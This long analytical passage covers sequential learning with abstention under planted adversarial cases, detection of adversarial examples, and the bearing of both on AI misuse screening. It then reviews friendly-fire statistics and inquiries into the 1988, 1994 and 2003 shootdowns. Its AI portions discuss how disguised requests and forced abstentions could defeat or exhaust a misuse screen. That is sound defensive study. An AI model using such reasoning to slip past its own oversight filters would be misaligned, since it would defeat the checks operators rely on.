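A learner's score does not rise when it abstains on a planted case. Goel and colleagues allow any number of planted cases, so a learner penalized for every abstention could not keep its score low.

A ten-round example shows how the scoring works. Suppose every case has a reading from 0 to 100 and is hostile if, and only if, the reading is at or above a cut-off of 61. At the start, the learner knows only that 0 is benign and 100 is hostile. One strategy always answers, guessing that the cut-off is halfway between the highest reading known to be benign and the lowest known to be hostile. A more cautious strategy abstains on any reading between those two.

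| Round | Source | Reading | Truth | Always answers | Abstains in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ordinary | 30 | benign | correct | abstains, 1 point |
| 2 | ordinary | 80 | hostile | correct | abstains, 1 point |
| 3 | planted | 58 | benign | false alarm, 1 point | abstains, free |
| 4 | ordinary | 20 | benign | correct | correct |
| 5 | planted | 66 | hostile | miss, 1 point | abstains, free |
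| 6 | ordinary | 90 | hostile | correct | correct |
| 7 | planted | 61 | hostile | miss, 1 point | abstains, free |
| 8 | ordinary | 45 | benign | correct | correct |
| 9 | planted | 60 | benign | false alarm, 1 point | abstains, free |
| 10 | ordinary | 70 | hostile | correct | correct |
| Score | | | | 4 | 2 |

The adversary places each planted case between the learner's guess and the true cut-off, so the guess is always wrong. On a finer scale, he could do this forever. The cautious strategy never makes a mistake, and the gap soon becomes so narrow that ordinary cases rarely fall into it. Goel and colleagues proved that the strategy's expected score over T rounds is at most 2 log T, or about 28 for a million rounds. They weight a miss and a false alarm equally and only mention that the weights could differ. If a miss counted as much as 100 false alarms, the scores in the table would be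 202 and 2.

With richer families of rules, a learner that abstains whenever it is uncertain may abstain nearly all the time. If hostile readings can form several separate bands, for example, almost any new reading might belong to a band the learner has not yet seen. Goel and colleagues' general algorithm therefore sometimes answers when it is unsure, provided it would learn enough from a mistake.

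For each new case, the algorithm calculates how much uncertainty about the rule would remain if the case were hostile, and how much if it were benign. If at least 60 per cent would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty. If that answer is wrong, the correct one leaves less than 60 per cent, so every mistake removes more than 40 per cent of the uncertainty and the algorithm can't make many. Abstentions on ordinary cases are also rare, because these cases seldom leave much uncertainty both ways.

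On average, the classifier makes at most d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d ordinary cases. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) improved these limits. For d = 10 and T = 1 million cases, the limit on mistakes falls from about 1,380 to about 480, and the limit on ordinary abstentions from 60 to 2.

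### Not knowing what is normal

These guarantees rest on the strong assumption that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases in advance. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the simplest way to estimate the quantities the 2023 algorithm needs would take a number of samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d.

They also proved that for some families, even with a VC dimension of 1, a learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution must make a combined total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions that grows at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of cases. For a million cases, that is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knows the distribution can keep the total to about 50.

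Their proof divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own pattern of cases. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the adversary plants the others. The learner can't tell which block is ordinary. If it abstains on a case, the chance that the case was ordinary is about 1 in √T. If it answers, its chance of a mistake is about the same. Whatever the learner does, each round therefore adds about 1/√T to the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on ordinary cases, which comes to about √T over T rounds.

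Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that the learner must also trade mistakes against wrongful abstentions. Their lower bound implies that over a million cases, if a learner's expected number of mistakes is below about 3, some adversary can force at least 5,000 wrongful abstentions. If the learner keeps wrongful abstentions below 50, some adversary can force at least 312 mistakes. They also gave the first algorithm that works for every family with a finite VC dimension d without knowing the ordinary distribution, although its total error over T cases grew like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), which matches the lower bound.

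Those two algorithms work for every such family only if the adversary fixes all the planted cases in advance. Real attackers watch what gets through and adjust. Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees against adaptive adversaries only for families with extra structure, such as linear rules, which weigh several measurements and compare the total with a cut-off. Even for linear rules, the bound includes a term of p⁵ log⁵ T for p measurements and T cases. With ten measurements and a million cases, that term is about 50 billion (before an unspecified constant), so the bound is too large to be useful at any realistic scale.

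An AI company therefore has a considerable advantage if its record of ordinary requests is free of unnoticed imitators.

### Cases that the adversary alters

In another line of work, the adversary starts with a genuine case and changes it. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Balcan, Blum and colleagues studied image classifiers in which a tiny change to a picture greatly changes the network's internal description of it. They assumed the adversary can move this description any distance, but only in a random direction.

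The adversary then has a probability close to one half of succeeding against a classifier that must always answer, for nearly every member of at least one class. The classes have to divide up the whole space of descriptions, so at least one class fills no more than half of any large region, and a long enough move ends outside it about half the time. If the classifier answers only when a case is very close to a known example, the adversary almost always fails, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction hardly ever passes close to an example of the wrong class. He can still prevent a correct answer, since most of his moves make the classifier abstain.

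*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if a classifier keeps its boundaries and abstains over a larger region, its adversarial error falls but its ordinary error rises. An abstention counts as an error on ordinary cases but not on altered ones. The result follows almost directly from these definitions, because the added region contains ordinary cases that the classifier would have answered correctly and altered cases that it would have got wrong.

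The theorem compares a region only with a larger one that contains it, so a region in a different place could be better on both counts. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) found such an improvement in experiments. Their baseline abstained on everything within a fixed distance of the boundary between classes. A network they trained to classify and abstain at the same time had lower error on both ordinary and altered images, though its class boundaries also differed from the baseline's.

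In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues designed a classifier that either abstains or gives an answer with a radius. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary moved the case by less than the radius and the true rule belongs to the assumed family. They proved that no other classifier with this guarantee can offer a larger radius for any case.

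They also considered the case where only one class has a reason to disguise itself. When a bank screens loan applications, for example, only applicants who deserve refusal do. Misuse screening is similar, because attackers imitate legitimate users and hardly anyone does the reverse. This case is easier than one where both classes disguise themselves, because a classifier that withstands disguise by both also withstands disguise by one.

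### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Noticing that something is wrong with a case in order to abstain isn't much easier than working out what the case really is, if the adversary can make any change up to a fixed size. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 without ever abstaining.

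The classifier copies the detector's answer if the detector accepts the altered case. Otherwise, it searches all cases within ε/2 of the altered one for a case the detector accepts, and uses the detector's answer for that case. The original is within ε/2 of the altered case, so the search succeeds if the detector accepts the original. Every case in the search is within ε of the original, where by assumption the detector never accepts a wrong answer. The search would usually take far too long to run, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers.

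He used this to test published claims. If a detector is right for 90 per cent of images even when an adversary may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255, that implies a classifier that is right for 90 per cent when the limit is 4 levels. The best existing classifier managed about 79 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Researchers who re-examined many of these detectors broke them completely.

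Tramèr concluded that letting a classifier abstain when it detects an attack hardly improves robustness, while Balcan and colleagues found a large benefit in 2020, but the two results assume different adversaries. Tramèr's adversary can make any change up to a limited size, while theirs can make changes of unlimited size but only in a random direction. Neither model fits someone who writes a disguised request well, because he can choose every word. Tramèr's result is still a good reason to distrust any screen that is said to detect attacks much better than it classifies requests.

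### When the adversary wants an abstention

Letting a classifier abstain without penalty makes sense in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer chip that guesses which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. If the chip abstains, it waits and runs at normal speed, so an adversary who provokes an abstention does no damage.

In air defence or misuse screening, an adversary who forces abstentions may achieve a good deal, because each one takes up a reviewer, an interceptor or a few minutes of a crew's attention. In the ten-round example, the cautious strategy abstained six times. If each abstention added two-thirds of a point, its score would rise to 4, the same as for always answering, and at a full point it would do worse. An adversary who can plant any number of cases can also make the total penalty as large as he likes. *Towards optimally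 abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) addresses the batch problem with a fixed penalty for every abstention, which suits a human reviewer better. But a fixed penalty doesn't account for what happens when the reviewers have no time left and the service must either block everyone or let everyone through.

An adversary could also try to make the learner abstain on other people's cases. The theorems cover this because they count abstentions on ordinary cases against the learner. Edelman and Goel call a case attackable if an adversary could plant earlier cases that would make the learner abstain on it, and their algorithms keep the number of such cases small. The 2023 paper by Balcan and colleagues covers an adversary who alters a case so that the classifier can no longer guarantee that its answer is correct. They proved that, for some simple families of rules, small alterations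 cannot do this to most cases.

### When the evidence does not settle the answer

The sequential theorems assume that two cases that look the same to the learner have the same correct label. A perfect imitator breaks this assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a weaker assumption, under which even the best rule in the family is wrong about a share η of cases. They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and wrongful abstentions below the order of √η. If the best rule errs on 1 per cent of cases, this lower limit is roughly 10 per cent. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends Goel and colleagues' model to labels that are sometimes wrong at random. Random errors are easier to handle than imitation, because an imitator chooses which cases will mislead.

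AI systems also face a computational limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient input filter can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones.

The sequential theorems also require the learner to see the correct label after each round. Recent algorithms by Yu and Blanchard, and later by Blanchard and colleagues, work without the label when the learner abstains but still need it when the learner answers. An AI company usually has the opposite problem, since it seldom learns the correct label for requests it answered.

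## What fratricide statistics measure

Armies also often fail to learn what they fired at. A gunner who hits a friend in the dark may never find out, and the victim's unit may blame the enemy. Some who do know keep quiet. George Washington left the circumstances of the Loyalhanna shooting out of the reports he sent his superiors the next day.

The usual statistic for friendly fire is the share of a force's casualties that it causes. For years, military writers put this at about 2 per cent. Surveys that tried to trace every wound put it between 10 and 24 per cent. Even the better figure is a poor measure of how often soldiers mistake a friend for an enemy, because it also depends on how many casualties the enemy inflicts.

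### The origin of "two percent"

Shrader's *Amicicide* (1982) collected 269 friendly fire incidents, mostly from American operations in the Second World War and Vietnam. He concluded that friendly fire seemed to account for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle". He could not calculate a percentage from his collection because nobody knew how many other incidents had gone unrecorded, so he relied on a few scattered figures. Friendly fire had hit two of the first 100 Americans wounded in Korea. Army tables listed 1.9 percent of the wounded in that war under accidents with their own side's weapons, and 2.85 percent of hostile deaths in Southeast Asia under "misadventure". Shrader called the data "slim and slippery" and did not know exactly what either category covered.

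His remaining clue came from Alexandre Percin, a French general who blamed French artillery for 75,000 of France's 4.9 million casualties in the First World War, or 1.5 per cent. *Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992), a paper from the US Army Surgeon General's office, traced this number to a 1915 survey of rear hospitals, which found that French shells had caused 2.2 per cent of the artillery wounds there. Percin applied that percentage to all French casualties from artillery in the war. His figure leaves out casualties from French rifles, machine guns and grenades, and the survey could not include men who died before reaching a rear hospital.

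Percin thought the figure was far too low, and used it because both sides in a dispute over the army's losses would accept it. An American infantry textbook then repeated the 75,000 without his warning. Shrader eventually told the *Washington Post* that his own 2 per cent "wasn't by any means scientifically derived". The Dupuy Institute's December 2025 blog post *A Friendly Fire Discussion* still gives 2 per cent as the original estimate, tentatively credits it to a different source, and adds that it was probably low.

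### How the surveys identified the shooter

Sa'adah defines a casualty survey as one that covers everyone hit in a particular battle or period and looks for positive evidence of who caused each wound. Without a complete list of casualties, a collection of incidents can establish only a minimum figure for fratricide.

James Hopkins, an army doctor, carried out the first such survey of American troops almost alone. He served as a battalion surgeon on the Pacific island of New Georgia in 1943 and in Burma in 1944, where every casualty passed through his aid station. He recorded how each man was hit, then interviewed survivors in rest camps to fill the gaps. He was mainly interested in body armour. By his own broad definition, friendly fire caused 18 per cent of the casualties. Sa'adah reviewed the case summaries and lowered the figure to 14 per cent by removing cases that would not meet the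 Army training command's narrower definition. These included men hurt while cleaning weapons and one killed by an ammunition case that broke loose from its parachute.

In 1944 the Army assigned a team to Bougainville, another Pacific island, that included three surgeons and a pathologist. The team could X-ray the wounded, send recovered fragments to weapons specialists and perform autopsies. Friendly fire caused 15 per cent of all deaths in the battle but 24 per cent of the deaths the team examined by autopsy. The autopsies may have caught cases that the ordinary inquiry missed. The difference could also come from how the team chose bodies, which depended on its workload and their condition, or from chance, since a sample of only 91 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 33 per cent.

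The large Vietnam survey of 1967 to 1969 was not designed to study friendly fire, so Sa'adah estimated it by counting casualties from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery. Together they accounted for 11 per cent of casualties. This figure omits casualties from friendly grenades and mortars, which he could not tell from the enemy's.

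A weapon is weaker evidence than a witness, however, because the enemy can capture it. Steinweg notes in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* that the Viet Cong used some captured M16s. A closer study of 11 men killed by M16 bullets attributed four deaths to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and left the other six unclear. Identifying friendly fire by weapon would have failed in Korea, because whole Chinese units carried American rifles. A photograph in one medical report from that war shows 12 bullets removed from American casualties, six of them of American calibre.

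The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted Sa'adah's comparison of these surveys with the official count from the 1991 Gulf War. The percentages below use the Army's narrow definition where the data allow it.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Friendly fire's share of deaths | Friendly fire's share of all casualties | Main evidence of who fired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% | Interviews and a surgeon's own records |
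| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% | Interviews, X-rays and recovered fragments |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 91 deaths | 24% | not applicable | Autopsy |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | not calculated | about 11% | Type of weapon |
| Vietnam autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 deaths | 10% | not applicable | Type of weapon |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 615 | 24% (35 of 148) | 17% | Uranium traces and inquiries into suspected cases |

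None of these was a random sample of its war, and the two Pacific surveys describe jungle fighting at close quarters. Still, they used different methods and all found rates at least five times higher than 2 per cent. Smaller records also show rates above 2 per cent. According to Steinweg, a regimental doctor's log from France in 1918 lists at least eight of 82 combat casualties as caused by friendly fire. Friendly fire also killed three of the 23 Americans who died in action in Panama in 1989. The Dupuy Institute quotes a Canadian study of metal fragments taken from Allied casualties in early 1945, which attributed between 7 and 21 per cent of them to friendly artillery alone.

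### Why the 1991 count was so high

American tanks in the Gulf War fired shells made of depleted uranium, a dense metal that leaves an easily detected trace on anything it hits. The Iraqi army had no such shells, so a trace of uranium on a wrecked American vehicle showed that American fire had hit it. In earlier wars, a similar wreck might have been counted as a loss to enemy fire.

In the Solomon Islands in 1942, American warships put dye in some of their shells, a different colour for each ship, so that gunners could tell their own splashes from those of other ships. After a night battle, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits marked in green, the colour of another American cruiser, San Francisco. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that physical evidence of this sort has often revealed friendly fire that nobody involved had suspected.

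The uranium test made the 1991 figure more accurate than earlier ones but harder to compare with them, because some of the apparent increase since Vietnam came from better detection. The test works only for hits by uranium shells, so a man shot with an American rifle could still be counted as hit by enemy fire. Sa'adah therefore regarded the 35 deaths as a minimum, since investigators had looked into suspicious cases, while a true survey would have examined every case without presuming who fired.

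### Choosing the denominator

During the main combat phase of the invasion of Iraq, from 21 March to 30 April 2003, 139 Americans and 33 Britons died. The share due to friendly fire depends on whether the total includes deaths from accidents and illness.

| Deaths in Iraq, 21 March to 30 April 2003 | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly fire | 19 | 6 |
| Enemy action | 90 | 8 |
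| Accidents, natural causes and unconfirmed | 30 | 19 |
| Friendly fire as a share of all deaths | 14% | 18% |
| Friendly fire as a share of combat deaths | 17% | 43% |

Fratricide accounts for a similar share of all deaths in the two countries, but its share of combat deaths is two and a half times as high for the British as for the Americans, chiefly because the enemy killed only eight Britons. The British figure is also very unstable, because four of the six victims died in two incidents. Without those incidents, fratricide's share of British combat deaths would have been 20 per cent.

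Some officers have argued for comparing friendly-fire deaths with the losses a force inflicts on the enemy. By that measure the American record in the Gulf War looks excellent, since the 35 American friendly-fire deaths equal less than 0.2 per cent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi deaths. Steinweg objected that an Iraqi bombed 200 miles behind the front was never a target for American ground troops, so his death shows nothing about how carefully they fired. He also complained that the Army's three main training centres each used a different measure. One compared friendly-fire hits with friendly losses, another compared them with shots fired, and the third reported only the total. An Army newsletter had printed the incompatible figures side by side.

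Counting incidents over time avoids some of these problems. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) describes a catalogue that British defence scientists began in 1996 and which had grown to about 2,600 incidents. For three wars in which they thought they knew of most British incidents, the scientists divided the number of those incidents by the number of "unit-days". A unit-day is one battalion-sized unit in the field for one day.

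| | Falklands, 1982 | Kuwait, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British incidents | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| Unit-days | 242 | 87 | 637 |
| Incidents per unit-day | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The British rate in Iraq was the lowest of the three, even though friendly fire caused 43 per cent of British combat deaths in that campaign. A sample from Normandy in 1944 gave about 0.1. Syms called the rates broadly similar and concluded that human error matters more than technology, at least over 60 years. The Kuwait rate was roughly three times the others, so it doesn't fit that description very well. He attributed the difference to a short, intense campaign. That is plausible, but it also shows that a day is a crude unit of exposure, since some days bring many chances to shoot the wrong person and others none.

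### Why none of these is a false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate is the number of friends that soldiers fired on divided by the number of friends they had to identify, and casualty records leave out the second number.

Suppose that in each of two campaigns, soldiers get 10,000 friendly vehicles in their sights and wrongly fire on ten, killing one person each time. The false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent in both. If the enemy kills 30 people in the first campaign and 990 in the second, friendly fire accounts for 25 per cent of combat deaths in the first and 1 per cent in the second, even though the soldiers were equally careful.

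The Gulf War resembles the first campaign. Had the Iraqis killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 per cent of the total and might have attracted little notice. The extreme case is Kiska, an Aleutian island that 35,000 American and Canadian troops invaded in thick fog in August 1943. Steinweg reports 28 dead and 50 wounded after a day of fighting, and calls all of them fratricide because the Japanese had already left. He offers this as evidence that high rates are believable. Kiska does show how badly frightened troops can misjudge a situation, but with no enemy there to inflict casualties, the rate was bound to be 100 per cent.

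Friendly casualties are also a poor measure of false alarms. A gunner who mistakes a friend for an enemy, fires and misses has made a false alarm but caused no casualty. Shooting a civilian is a false alarm too, but fratricide figures exclude it.

Friendly fire also kills people whom nobody misidentified. By official count, American bombers killed 111 Americans and wounded 490 near Saint-Lô in Normandy on 25 July 1944. Many crews were aiming at dust that the first bombs had raised over the German lines, and the wind was blowing it back towards American infantry. Artillery and air attacks on ground troops make up nearly three-quarters of Shrader's 269 incidents, and gunners firing at a map reference usually can't see whom they hit.

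### Causes

Shrader examined 58 incidents in which ground troops fired on friendly ground troops and assigned each a main cause. Misidentification accounted for 26 per cent and poor coordination between units for 45 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment's chart of causes gives identical percentages for the same number of incidents. The percentages differed greatly between theatres of war.

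| Theatre | Misidentification | Inexperience or poor discipline | Coordination | Unknown | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, Second World War | 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Pacific, Second World War | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 15 | 11 | 26 | 6 | 58 |

Misidentification was the main cause of two-thirds of the European incidents and none of the Pacific ones. Shrader blamed the difficult terrain in the Pacific and Vietnam, where units lost track of each other. So the overall figure of 26 per cent depends partly on how many incidents he happened to find in each place.

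It also depends on allowing only one main cause per incident. The British catalogue allows several, and Syms found identification failures in 40 per cent of its incidents with a known cause and command and control errors in 37 per cent, often in the same incident. The average was 1.5 causes per incident, which he thought much too low because researchers who investigate an incident further tend to find more.

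Poor coordination and misidentification are hard to separate because one often leads to the other. A gunner whose commanders have wrongly told him that no friendly unit is ahead will take almost any vehicle there for an enemy. In the cost-weighted rule, this error is a wrong base rate. Better knowledge of where friends are would correct the base rate, while an IFF device would supply better evidence about the particular vehicle, and either might stop him from firing. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if the forces had either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF. Advocates of each remedy could therefore correctly claim that it would prevent most of the same incidents.

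### Training battles

At the US Army's National Training Center in California, weapons fire coded laser pulses, and sensors on people and vehicles record the hits. A computer can often match a hit to the weapon that fired, which removes much of the difficulty historians faced. In *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Goldsmith (1986) reviewed the records of 83 battles and found 18 cases in which a vehicle "killed" a friendly one.

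Goldsmith asked what information would have prevented each fratricide. In half, the victim was in a friendly formation with no enemy nearby, and the shooter needed only to know where that unit was. In a third, the shooter needed the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining three cases, a sixth of the total, the victim was close to enemy vehicles, and only an IFF device could have reliably distinguished it. Three cases are too few to estimate that proportion well. Early data from another training area, Hohenfels in Germany, instead suggested that misidentification mattered more there than disorientation, perhaps because nearby hills helped crews know where they were.

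He estimated that friendly fire caused at least 1 per cent of the training force's vehicle losses. The true figure could be considerably higher, because the system failed to identify the shooter in at least 40 per cent of kills and did not track most infantry weapons. The opposing force was also very good and trained on the same ground all year, so it inflicted heavy losses. These lowered friendly fire's share of the total, as losses to a stronger Iraqi army would have done.

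A different measure from the same centre gives much worse figures. Steinweg cites studies from 1986 to 1990 in which 11 per cent of direct-fire shots were fired at friends. The figure ranged from 5.6 per cent in one kind of defence to 25.4 per cent in deliberate attacks. If each shot is treated as an alarm, this is the share of alarms that were false. It still leaves out the friends nobody fired at, and it rises with the proportion of friends among the vehicles in view, so attacking troops need not have been any worse at telling friend from foe. For artillery, Goldsmith found that 3.6 per cent of missions struck friendly forces and 33 per cent struck on or near the enemy, so about one in ten of these missions struck friends. The simulation assumed that the guns fired exactly where they were told, so these errors came from the people and procedures directing them.

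Training data also show why a simple count can't separate sensitivity from the criterion. Friendly fire rose at very short range in the centre's tank battles, and air defence exercises showed a similar pattern. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the crews with the shortest-range weapons misidentified aircraft most often, because a jet is very close before they can fire. These crews may have been worse at recognising aircraft, or they may have been equally good at it but required less evidence before shooting. Telling which would require knowing how often the same crews let enemy aircraft go.

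### Deception is missing from the records

The record after 2001 consists largely of official death counts and catalogues of incidents. In the Dupuy Institute's post, Christopher Lawrence wrote that he knew of no definitive study of friendly-fire casualties since the Second World War. The British catalogue lists more incidents for the 2000s than for any decade since the 1940s, but Syms attributed this to better reporting. His team searched the internet for new cases every week, but still found that it usually took several years for inquiries and memoirs to make clear what had happened in an incident.

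Shrader's categories of cause do not include enemy deception. Syms lists the catalogue's main fields, including the time and place, who attacked whom, whether the victims fired back, and the losses. None of these fields records whether an enemy had been posing as a friend, but Syms also mentions nine categories of cause without naming them, and one of those might cover it.

The omission is understandable, because people killed by an enemy who passes as a friend are casualties of enemy action and belong in a different list. But imitation can also lead to friendly fire later, when the defenders change their rules. On 23 January 1945, American artillery opened fire ahead of an attack by the 3rd Infantry Division on the town of Osheim. The leading battalion reported that shells were landing on its men, and the gunners stopped. They added range and tried again, with the same result. The shells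 came from German tanks, which had waited for the American barrage to begin so that their fire would pass for American shells falling short. The division later ordered its gunners to finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought this might have contributed to later friendly-fire casualties. In Shrader's scheme, those would count simply as artillery incidents.

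## Inquiries into single identification failures

One American missile caused two of the six British friendly-fire deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A casualty table records only the deaths, but the RAF officers who investigated them worked out how a missile crew following its orders shot down an aircraft that was also following its own. Investigators of a single shootdown can often trace the final error back through earlier errors made over hours or months. The four shootdowns with completed inquiries described below happened in 1988, 1994, 2003 and 2024, and none involved an enemy posing as a friend.

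### The Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

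The trouble began with the Tornado's IFF. Its encrypted mode, Mode 4, worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times and found them correctly set. There was a procedure for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it.

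The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, and that night it was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had little information about what other aircraft were in the sky. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board thought the poor communications might have made those codes harder to get.

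When the Tornado started to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The programmers had based these criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so it was not separate evidence from the symbol, though it may have looked that way.

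The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and included little on false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Board listed eight contributory factors. It was much more confident about some of the missed chances than about others.

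| Safeguard | What would have stopped the shot | The Board's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Tornado's IFF | Answering the encrypted question | This would have prevented the launch |
| Cockpit warning | Alerting the crew to the fault, so that they could follow the procedure for a dead IFF | The crew needed to know of the fault to use the procedure |
| Computer's criteria | Matching only the missiles Iraq was known to have | The criteria should have been much tighter |
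| Mode 1 codes | Letting the battery ask a second, unencrypted question | Their absence made the accident more likely |
| Communications | Showing the crew the wider air picture | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friend |
| Rules of engagement | Keeping friendly aircraft from qualifying as self-defence targets | The rules were not robust enough |
| Training and doctrine | Waiting for the flight path to change | The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
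| Airspace planning | Routing aircraft with the Patriots' positions in mind | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

The value of the Mode 1 codes is debatable. If the power failure disabled the whole IFF unit, the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 question either. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, presented the Board's findings to Parliament and said that no single cause was to blame, as is usual in aircraft accidents (Caplin, 2004). People often describe such accidents as a chain of errors in which avoiding any one error would have saved the aircraft. That is roughly right here, but it can make the accident sound like an incredible coincidence, when the safeguards were not fully independent. The battery's missing equipment left it without the wider air picture and perhaps without the Mode 1 codes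 as well. Suppose five safeguards each fail on one night in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all five fail together on one night in 100,000. If two of them always fail together because they depend on the same radio set, the figure is one night in 10,000.

The broad criteria also reflected a mistake about base rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one friendly aircraft in 100 has a dead IFF, and that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past the battery for every real anti-radiation missile. The battery will then encounter ten friendly aircraft with a dead IFF for each missile. If the criteria fit almost any aircraft descending to land, the flight path does little to distinguish these aircraft from missiles, and firing makes sense only if losing the battery is at least ten times as bad as killing a friendly crew. This is why the Board wanted criteria based on the known Iraqi threat.

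Waiting would have been a safe and effective check, as it turned out, but it seemed dangerous to a crew who believed that a missile was about to hit them. The commander of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the Board's work, proposed checking at a safer moment, by having every aircraft exchange an IFF question and answer with a control authority just after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

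On 2 April 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). A second loss so soon suggests that the danger extended beyond one British aircraft with a faulty power supply.

### Knowledge that never reached the shooter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, notes that the aircraft did not respond to several radio challenges. But the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that it had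 been sending a civilian IFF code, not the military code officers believed they had seen.

The ship had the right evidence on board. Data tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending the same civilian code throughout, while people in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes this mismatch and adds that another American warship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. If so, the two crews reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, and one obvious difference between them is that the Vincennes was in a gunfight.

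The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted an officer for passing information to the captain without properly verifying it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. The captain thus required proof that the aircraft was harmless, as a carrier's defenders would, and a civilian code could hardly provide it because a fighter can send one too.

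In the next case, the shooters made a further check, but it misled them. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An American AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for warning and controlling all aircraft in the operation, including the helicopters. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were there because their orders contained no details of the helicopter flight and the AWACS controller did not pass them on.

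The fighters got no valid reply from encrypted IFF, and the Air Force could only list possible reasons, such as a wrong code setting. The lead pilot then flew past for a visual check. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* puts his speed at about 450 knots and his position at 500 feet above the helicopters and 1,000 feet to one side. The helicopters were flying at 130 knots in a deep valley. If he was flying in the same direction, he was gaining on them by more than 500 feet a second. He reported two Hinds, which are Soviet-made attack helicopters. Such a brief look can make a pilot much more confident even though it provides little evidence.

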